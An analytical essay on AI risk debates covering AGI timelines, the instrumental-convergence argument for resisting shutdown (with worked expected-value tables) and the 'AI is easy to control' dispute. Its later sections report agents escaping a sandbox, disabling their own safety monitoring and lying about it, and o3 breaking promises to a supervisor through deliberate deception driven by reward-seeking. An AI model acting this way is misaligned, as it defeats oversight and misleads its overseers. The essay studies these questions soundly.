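In his 2024 essay, Bengio conceded that dialogue systems did not reason and plan as well as people and often behaved inconsistently. But AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, already planned better than people at Go. He thought the missing breakthrough would combine GPT-4's knowledge with AlphaGo's planning, and warned that "some trick on top of current methods" might be enough to reach AGI.

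Developers soon found a trick of roughly this kind. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led a model to a successful answer, to teach language models to reason at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

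Bengio's concession is now out of date, at least for hard problems whose answers people can check. About 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). In December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by one of its models that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

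AI has also become good at AI research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts.

Someone who still thinks AGI is decades away therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on AI being bad at reasoning. One possible argument is that AI is unreliable, since an AI that can prove a famous theorem may still fail at an ordinary office task.

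### Hundreds of thousands of researchers

Some people expect AI to equal human experts but never to go much further. Bengio replies that to go further, AI would only have to match the best AI researchers at their work. Hundreds of thousands of copies could then work without rest, possibly all within one company, and build better AI that sped up the work. Bengio thinks this could lead from AGI to superintelligence within months. Computers can also share what they learn much faster than people can, because they exchange trillions of model parameters while human language carries only a few bits per second.

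The Navier–Stokes result shows that a company can already put thousands of agents to work on one problem. But a thousand times as many researchers won't make research a thousand times as fast. Copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, and they need computing power both to run and to do experiments. Any step that still requires people also holds up the rest. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the remainder at their old pace. Research then goes

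1 / (1 − *f*)

times as fast. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast, and if it does 90 percent, ten times as fast. At 99 percent the gain is a hundredfold. When AI does everything, people no longer set any limit, although a shortage of chips still would. The argument is therefore much stronger for AI that replaces researchers completely than for AI that does most of their work. The TasteVal result is important because computing power for experiments is one of the likeliest bottlenecks, and a model that chooses its experiments well needs less of it.

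### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better argument for calm, because it does not depend on AI staying weak. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world gradually, and they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades.

They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes. Researchers invent something, such as a new way of training models; companies turn it into products; people and firms choose to use them; and organizations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Every stage takes time, and what people learn from using one generation of products helps developers build the next.

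Self-driving cars are one of their main examples. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could expand their tests only gradually. Another example is a sepsis-detection tool that did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

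In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan recalls Hinton saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. Projections still show radiology growing for decades, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts about jobs. Narayanan says this growth doesn't seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at any particular task. He also notes that 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

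Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when developers build it, so companies, regulators and courts get many chances to shape its effects. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that this would remain true even if AI progressed very fast, and that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view.

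Their view is hard to test because no new model can weaken it, but in a footnote they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the cycle in which AI systems design better AI systems. They don't expect this cycle to produce superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the technology.

### The reply from the *AI 2027* side

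Scott Alexander and the other *AI 2027* forecasters responded in 2025 with the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most careful users of AI, while the boldest users determine how fast it spreads. One of their examples is the chatbot Grok, which millions of people kept asking questions after a poorly tested update led it to call itself "MechaHitler". They also cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

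Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures mix serious uses with trivial ones. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users tried one on any given day. Their argument is stronger here, because the number of doctors who have used AI is a poor measure of how much it has changed medicine.

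However, the forecasters' main argument depends mostly on AI use by AI companies, governments and armed forces, rather than by doctors. An AI company needs no regulator's permission to use its latest model for research, and its staff already know how to use it. If AI speeds up AI research, caution in hospitals won't slow that research down. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for calm also has a large gap, because they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

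The forecasters also doubt that the history of self-driving cars shows a natural limit on how fast AI can progress. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI may have needed decades only because it learns less from each example, and that could improve. One reader, who had taught people to ride motorcycles, objected that learners may already have much of the skill, perhaps from balancing on two feet, and only need to connect it to new controls. If so, the comparison with teenagers is misleading, although AI could still learn to need fewer examples.

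Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasters replied that evolution did not select people for accurate forecasting, so human performance is probably not the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor said this missed their point, because people forecast better as their tools improve, and AI is one of those tools. Their prediction about forecasting has barely held so far. In a comparison that Metaculus ran in summer 2026, the ten best bots statistically tied with ten professionals, after trailing far behind in 2025.

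The two sides also disagreed about which dangers deserve attention. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements effectively ruled out an impact. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war, because no observation could show that the chance of nuclear war is zero.

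The forecasters called the distinction incoherent and noted that estimates of nuclear war also vary widely. "Incoherent" seems too harsh, since the asteroid shows that the distinction makes sense in some cases. But the asteroid is an odd example for anyone who wants to give speculative risks less attention, because astronomers settled the question by looking harder. The forecasters' own comparison is with Covid in early 2020, when some people thought a pandemic was too speculative to prepare for, even though the virus was already spreading fast.

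The forecasters' last reply is to people who think superintelligence is a problem for another generation. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for what comes after the world they describe, and the forecasters guessed they meant 50 to 100 years. The forecasters argued that some preparation would be worthwhile even if superintelligence were that far off, just as people today wish earlier generations had prescribed fewer antibiotics.

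Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point, because they thought the forecasters had mostly talked past them and that they would probably do the same in return. They preferred moderated conversations, which had gone well. The forecasters had already described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

### The joint statement

In July 2025, some members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The resulting joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists eleven points of agreement. Asterisk published it that November.

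The first two concern what the statement calls strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* authors granted that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. As long as people still do some part of AI research, that part will slow down the rest, and progress will speed up only moderately. They also said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Three of them gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, each two to four years later than the same person's estimate when *AI 2027* was published.

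Narayanan and Kapoor granted that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the world will not be normal at all and their view will have failed. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that rapid AI improvement in secret could be catastrophic. These are large concessions from people many readers consider skeptics. Both sides also want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The table shows where the two sides still disagreed.

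| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Authors of *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company develop strong AGI in the laboratory? | No, it would need feedback from real use, which limits the pace | Yes, probably within ten years |
| What if AI automates AI research? | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, could still hold it back | Capabilities would grow extremely fast |
| Do high test scores mean that AI can do the job? | Often not, and people will do many jobs better for at least 50 years | Not always, but some tests show how close AI is to automating AI research |
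| Will other controls work if alignment fails? | They will help to manage the effects of AI | Only while AI is fairly weak |

The statement also contains a forecast that already looks too cautious. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts, AI did so more than two years before then. People chose the Navier–Stokes problem, but agents found the solution. Both sides also thought that until strong AGI arrived, AI would be unable to work on its own for long periods, which is hard to reconcile with 88 hours of work by thousands of agents. The rest of the forecast, that people will still do most jobs, has been correct so far.

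*AI 2027* was too bold in other ways. According to a 2026 discussion on Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* team reported that AI was progressing about 65 percent as fast as the scenario had predicted, and estimated that AI was speeding up its own development by only 17 percent of the predicted amount. The second figure is more damaging because the scenario depends on AI doing AI research.

### A slow economy and fast laboratories

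The economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Some economists are more hopeful. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports one expert's view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from AI. But The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from *The Economist*, puts that year's productivity growth at about 1.9 percent, just below the long-run average.

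Part of that growth may have nothing to do with technology, since output per hour also rises when firms work their staff and machines harder. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes this effect. It rose by 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5 percent. The comparison makes productivity growth look somewhat weaker than it is, because the bank's measure also leaves out the benefit of giving workers more equipment. Still, a large productivity boom from AI should have raised the measure by more.

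These figures can't settle the dispute, however. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Federal Reserve researchers Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), describes the usual order of events: a technology improves and gets cheaper, firms adopt it, and only then does productivity rise. *AI 2027* also predicts a fairly normal economy until AI automates AI research. Evidence about that automation has to come from inside the laboratories.

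The clearest sign that AI is advancing quickly comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers track progress by this skill, which skeptics dismissed as mere next-word prediction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, analyzes the log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the text that actually comes next.

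From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability that its models typically assign to the correct continuation used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

It is less clear that AI caused the acceleration by helping with the research. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research and spare computing power all at once. In that case, much of the jump is catching up, and the new pace may not last. nostalgebraist, also on LessWrong, makes a similar argument about a general index of AI capability in late 2026. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's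 did so in late 2025. Each company may have sped up just once, when it began training models to reason on a large scale.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss figures. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. But over a longer period, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. The evidence supports the claim that AI has been improving faster, but not that it has begun to drive its own improvement.

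AI companies are taking that possibility seriously. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss figures to support a proposal that companies agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor say such self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong.

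Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the economy, slow adoption protects people only from some dangers. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their argument about jobs but not their confidence about safety. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they agreed that the two questions are separate, because an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to change how they work. To counter misuse, they rely on what they call resilience, spreading defenses throughout society instead of trying to keep AI from people who would misuse it.

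They admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for this, and they especially blame a sclerotic federal government. That weakens their claim that ordinary institutions have time to adapt. Hospitals, utilities and public agencies are slow to adopt AI, and defenses have to spread through these same institutions. The delays that postpone AI's benefits could therefore also leave them exposed to attackers who adopt it immediately.

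## Why would a machine want anything, and could people not switch it off?

Someone can expect very capable AI within a few years and still see no reason for it to turn against anyone. On this view, software has no fear of death and no ambition, and its designers choose what it is for. Andreessen made this argument in his 2023 essay, writing that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will".

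LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the expert version of this objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own ancestors, who were often violent primates. Natural selection gave even the simplest animals a survival instinct. AI never went through natural selection, they say, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. They conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

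Pinker had argued much the same a year earlier, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He wrote that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody worries that they will swoop down and carry off cattle. He also attacked the King Midas scenario, in which an AI carries out an order too literally. In his view, it requires designers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI that can rewire human brains but can't understand a simple request. Bengio's comparison to tax lawyers, who know what the legislature intended but work for the client, is a good answer to the point about understanding, but it doesn't answer the point about testing.

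The thesis of instrumental convergence does not depend on resentment, ambition or instinct, so the objection does not refute it. The objection does work well against the fear, familiar from films, that machines will come to resent their owners, which is probably misplaced.

### How an ordinary task creates a reason to resist

Suppose a robot scores 10 points for finishing a task and nothing for failing, and there is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it has a 0.8 chance of finishing, so its expected score is 8. If it disables the switch, it loses 1 point for the time and effort but is certain to finish, so it scores 9. A system that picks the action with the highest expected score will disable the switch, even though the calculation gives no value to staying on for its own sake.

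More generally, let *p* be the chance that someone switches the robot off, *V* the value of the task and *c* the cost of disabling the switch. Complying is worth (1 − *p*)*V* and resisting is worth *V* − *c*, so resisting pays when

*pV* > *c*.

In the example, *pV* is 2 and *c* is 1. If the chance of a shutdown were only 5 percent, complying would be worth 9.5 and the robot would leave the switch alone. Instrumental convergence therefore means that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown, not that every goal leads to resistance in every situation. The reason gets stronger as the task becomes more valuable or a shutdown becomes more likely.

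Designers can respond by taking away points for resisting. A penalty of 5 reduces the value of disabling the switch from 9 to 4, so the robot complies. Any penalty above 1 point would work. This solves the problem if the robot has only one way to resist and the designers know about it. The table shows what happens when the task becomes more valuable or the robot has another option.

| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Interfere | Better score |
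|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8 | 9 | Interfere |
| Penalty of 5 for disabling the switch | 8 | 4 | Leave it alone |
| Same penalty, but the task is worth 100 | 80 | 94 | Interfere |
| Same penalty, but for 1.5 points of effort the robot can talk the operator out of using the switch | 8 | 8.5 | Interfere |

A bigger penalty fixes the third case but not the fourth, because the designers penalized only disabling the switch and didn't think of persuasion. They could penalize everything that makes a shutdown less likely, but then the robot would lose points for working so well that nobody wanted to stop it. They could instead award the robot its 10 points whenever someone switches it off. Complying would then be worth 10 points and resisting 9. But if the task took any effort, the robot would do best by provoking people into switching it off at once.

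### The 2019 exchange

LeCun posted the *Scientific American* article on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. In Russell's version, pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so *c* is zero and any chance of a shutdown, however small, makes pressing it part of the best plan for getting the coffee. He called this "a simple mathematical observation".

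LeCun answered that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared it to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. He proposed that designers put safeguard terms, like the penalty above, into the objective and keep a way to add new ones when the machine misbehaved. If that failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second AI solely to stop the first. He also noted that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee.

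Zador instead argued that killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan, because it would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect them. He added that a robot too powerful to be threatened by retaliation could simply put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Zador's argument gives a reason to think murder is less likely, but it doesn't show that people could switch the robot off.

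The argument then turned to Facebook, where LeCun directed AI research. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as ordinary engineering, in which people notice bad effects and change the objective. Russell thought it proved his own case, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. Both were right about what had happened, but the example can't settle their dispute, because the program that ranked Facebook posts had no means of stopping engineers from changing it. Russell's other example was more relevant because it involved resistance. He said fossil fuel companies foresaw global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully against attempts to restrain them. But those companies consist of people, who already have the drives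 that LeCun says machines lack.

Most of the participants conceded something. LeCun accepted that good objectives are hard to design, that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed set of incentives, and that mistakes would happen. He still expected machines to be much easier to control than people or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. Zador agreed that alignment is important and unsolved. Bengio, who mediated, granted LeCun's point about direct control and thought it reasonable to hope for a solution, but he worried that as systems become more powerful, errors will do more damage and leave less time to react. Russell conceded the least. He accepted that Facebook had fortunately been able to reset its objective, and that taxes or fines can correct a harm such as pollution, which is fairly easy to measure.

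Russell and LeCun still disagreed about whether anyone can specify the penalties well enough. LeCun thought designers could list the main dangers and patch the rest as they appeared, while Russell expected that the list would always miss something. Bengio suggested that they also differed in how much risk they would accept, and that LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9 percent chance of solving alignment while Russell would not. If failure meant extinction, the remaining 0.1 percent would amount to 8 million expected deaths, which is a serious reason for Russell's caution.

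Russell wanted to stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead make them uncertain about what people value. Suppose the robot treats a hand reaching for the switch as a sign that finishing the task would do harm, and estimates the value of finishing in those cases at −20 instead of 10. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) − 1, or 3, persuading the operator not to use it is worth 2.5, and leaving it alone is worth 8. The robot therefore has no reason to resist, even by methods its designers never imagined. This is an advantage over a list of penalties, but it lasts only as long as the robot believes that people know something it doesn't. If the robot trusted its own estimate of 10, it would again do better by disabling the switch, as in the first row.

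LeCun's best point in 2019 was that the argument had little to do with any existing system. AI programs learned to optimize an objective during training but then carried out their task without regard to it, so they could not invent new ways to pursue it in the real world. He said the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had the beginnings of a design for a machine that could.

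### Would people have chances to stop it?

Even a system with a reason to resist being switched off may be unable to. Eric Schmidt gave the simplest version of this argument in 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried. Pinker wrote in Popular Science that one can always imagine a tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer", and that the solution is straightforward: "Don't build one." He also quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who pointed out that an AI with a design for a faster chip would still need factories, energy and materials from all over the world to make it.

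Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave a more detailed version of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). When one species wipes out another, it usually does so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. A superintelligence would see that it depended on people, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so it would try to preserve humanity. It could do without people only if machines had taken over mining, shipping, chipmaking, power generation and construction. At each step toward such an economy, people could notice the danger and stop. Governments could also refuse to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

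Richards and colleagues consider the objection that an AI could persuade people to build what it needs. They answer that society should teach people to recognize manipulation and develop tools against it, as it already does with phishing. These measures are worth taking anyway, but many people still fall for phishing.

Their point about dependence is weaker than it looks. An AI that relies on power station workers needs their labor, which it could buy or extort, but not their permission to pursue its goals. Farmers depend on cattle without taking orders from them. Dependence would give the AI a reason to keep people alive until it could replace them, but no reason to let them correct it. If people survived only as maintenance staff for a system they could never again control, that would still be an existential catastrophe in the broader sense, which includes outcomes short of extinction.

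Swoboda and colleagues separate the checkpoints that come before a superintelligence exists from those that come after, and they think the later ones offer little protection. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion, hack into weapons systems, and copy itself onto many networks. It would foresee that people might try to switch it off, and it could become so entangled with power grids and banks that a shutdown would badly disrupt society.

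This reply comes close to begging the question. It assumes a superintelligence, which by definition far surpasses people, and infers that people could not outwit it. Richards and colleagues accepted such a system for the sake of argument, so they have little ground to object that it plans and persuades better than people do. But being better at everything does not guarantee victory from every starting position. A chess master who begins without a queen may well lose to a good amateur. Swoboda and colleagues say that a superintelligence would probably acquire resources without human help, but money and influence are mostly ways of getting people to help. People would still have to run the mines and power stations until robots could.

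The reply also starts from a finished superintelligence, so it skips the period when AI can already cause trouble but is still too weak to escape correction. Checkpoints are most useful in that period, though how useful depends on whether people recognize the danger in time and agree to act.

Swoboda and colleagues make a better case about the earlier checkpoints, where they don't assume that a superintelligence exists. New abilities often surprise developers, who understand little about how their systems work inside, and the tools for inspecting a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Companies that profit from pressing ahead will be tempted to play down warning signs. None of the leading companies joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model in late 2026 shows that a company can pause voluntarily,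 though its competitors did not have to pause with it. Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer is very close to what the people he criticizes are asking for, but they doubt that everyone will follow it.

Having many checkpoints gives little protection against a cause that could defeat all of them, such as a dangerous AI behaving well until it no longer needs to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five checkpoints and people have a 70 percent chance of stopping the AI at each. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a common cause that defeats all five, the overall chance of failure rises to about 10.2 percent, and adding more checkpoints could not bring it below 10 percent.

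### What agents did in 2026

LeCun's remark that no AI could find new ways of pursuing an objective in the real world no longer holds. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a July test of hacking ability in which an OpenAI agent got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated, used a previously unknown vulnerability, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had loosened the models' usual restrictions to see what they were capable of. Brinsa notes that the models were taking part in the test and had not developed a political agenda.

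Two later cases are more relevant to the off switch. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

The agent in the July test found a way around an obstacle, where a toaster would have stopped working. The basic case for worry requires goal pursuit only in this sense. The monitoring cases are harder to interpret. An agent might remove monitoring because it obstructs a task, because the agent has misunderstood an instruction, or to protect itself, and the behavior could look the same from outside.

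### Do models aim at the reward?

Experiments are a better way than incidents to find out what goal a model is pursuing, because researchers can rerun an experiment with one thing changed, which they can't do with an incident. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the right behavior, nobody can tell by watching which of these the model has learned.

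In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) changed what models believed to test whether they were seeking reward. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, then trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the opposite. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how an AI had behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

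Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task by breaking the promise. The late version of o3 broke it 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for the early version were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In one case the model called its plan "explicit deception" in its written reasoning, then carried it out.

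The first part of the study gives good evidence that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than more easily swayed by whatever it read. Before turning to honesty, Højmark and colleagues tested trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an imaginary European law. On average over 14 tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance among the other three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and uncertain on the others.

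The result may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The study was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes a model seek reward.

Seeking reward is also different from cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program that learned to spin a boat in circles in a racing game because this earned points. It cheated without knowing what a reward was. Conversely, a model may consider cheating on a test, decide that the grader would probably catch it, and do the work honestly. Such a model looks well behaved but may cheat when it thinks nobody is checking. This makes it harder to rely on Pinker's assurance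 that engineers will test AI before using it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, including seeking reward. Suppose a model makes 1,000 training attempts, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in 100 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards can earn one in all 1,000. With 500 kinds of task, the trick can earn a reward in only two attempts, while the general strategy can still earn one in all 1,000. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking that is very rare at the start can still outcompete other strategies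 if training is varied enough.

This weakens the argument from evolution. AI did not pass through natural selection, but reinforcement learning is also a selection process and can produce tendencies that no designer chose. LeCun and Zador are still right that evolution selected animals for surviving long enough to reproduce, whereas training selects models for their scores. A model loses no points if someone switches it off after it has finished its task, so training does little to make it fear being switched off.

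### Pursuing a goal and wanting to survive

Neither the incidents nor the reward-seeking experiments show a drive to survive. Højmark and colleagues did not threaten any model with shutdown. They distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means, for example to keep developers from modifying it. The second kind would be protecting itself, but they can't tell the two kinds apart with their method.

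The worked example suggests a way to tell the two apart. A system that resists only because a shutdown would interrupt its task should stop resisting when the task is finished or worth nothing, as LeCun said of the coffee robot, but a system with a drive to survive would keep resisting. An experimenter could therefore vary the value of the task and when the shutdown happens, and see whether resistance disappears when *pV* falls below *c*.

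The answer would matter for choosing a remedy, but it would matter less to someone trying to stop an agent halfway through a long and valuable task, because both kinds of system would then have a reason to interfere. LeCun's reassurance also applies less well to agents that run for days than to a robot that makes one trip to the coffee machine. Schmidt's plan requires people to notice that something is wrong before they switch the system off, which is harder if an agent has already weakened the monitoring and denies having done so.

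## Is alignment proving easier than the warnings said?

Some people who know the safety literature well accept that an AI could acquire dangerous goals, but think developers can prevent this without great difficulty. They argue from how developers actually train AI, so their arguments are harder to answer than those that treat AI as an ordinary appliance. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, is one of them, and puts the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1 percent. In Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, he says that many arguments people made before advanced AI existed "turned out to be totally wrong".

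### The case that AI is easy to control

Pope and Nora Belrose, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, made the case in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent.

Belrose and Pope compare training an AI to bringing up a child. Parents can't see or edit a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they're told just to rebel. Most people still grow up fairly decent. AI developers have much better tools, because they can read and change every number in a neural network. They train it by gradient descent, which measures the error in the network's output, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each of its billions of parameters would reduce that error, and then adjusts them all. Nobody can do this to a mouse's brain, let alone a child's.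 Belrose and Pope therefore call AIs "white boxes" and brains "black boxes". They argue that if crude methods work tolerably well on children, precise ones should work better on AIs.

Developers can also reset a model's memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which psychologists can't do with people. And models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they absorb human values along with everything else in it.

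Belrose and Pope even expect gradient descent to remove a secret plan to kill people. They argue that the parts of the network that do the plotting could be doing something useful instead, so training would gradually convert them. This is a good argument against a plot that sits idle during training, but a weaker one against a plot that helps the model score well. If a model works out what its grader rewards so that developers will trust it and leave it alone, it earns high scores partly because it is scheming, and gradient descent strengthens whatever raises the score. The growth of reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 shows that training can favor attention to the grader, though it doesn't show that any model has such a plot.

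The essay also argues that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, are not evidence that AI is hard to control. Belrose and Pope say that jailbreaking is a way of controlling AI. That is true for the user who writes the prompt, but not for the developer whose safeguards it bypasses.

### Where Byrnes agrees

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects future AI to work more like a brain, replied in December 2023 with *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He was tired of arguing about whether AI is a white box or a black box, and suggested two facts that everyone could accept. Developers can inspect and adjust every parameter of a language model, but it might take them decades to explain satisfactorily why the model answered "apple" and not "banana". Aircraft designers could explain a plane's odd behavior much sooner. Byrnes thinks neither fact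 should by itself make anyone an optimist or a pessimist.

Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more pessimistic in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He granted that access to the parameters is a reason for hope, but pointed out that research into what they mean is slow. He also worried that people may learn enough about these networks to make them more capable before they learn enough to align them. Pope answered that "white box" refers to optimizing a network directly, not to understanding it. This clarifies the claim but also narrows it. Developers can optimize only what they can measure, and without understanding the network they may not know what they have failed to measure.

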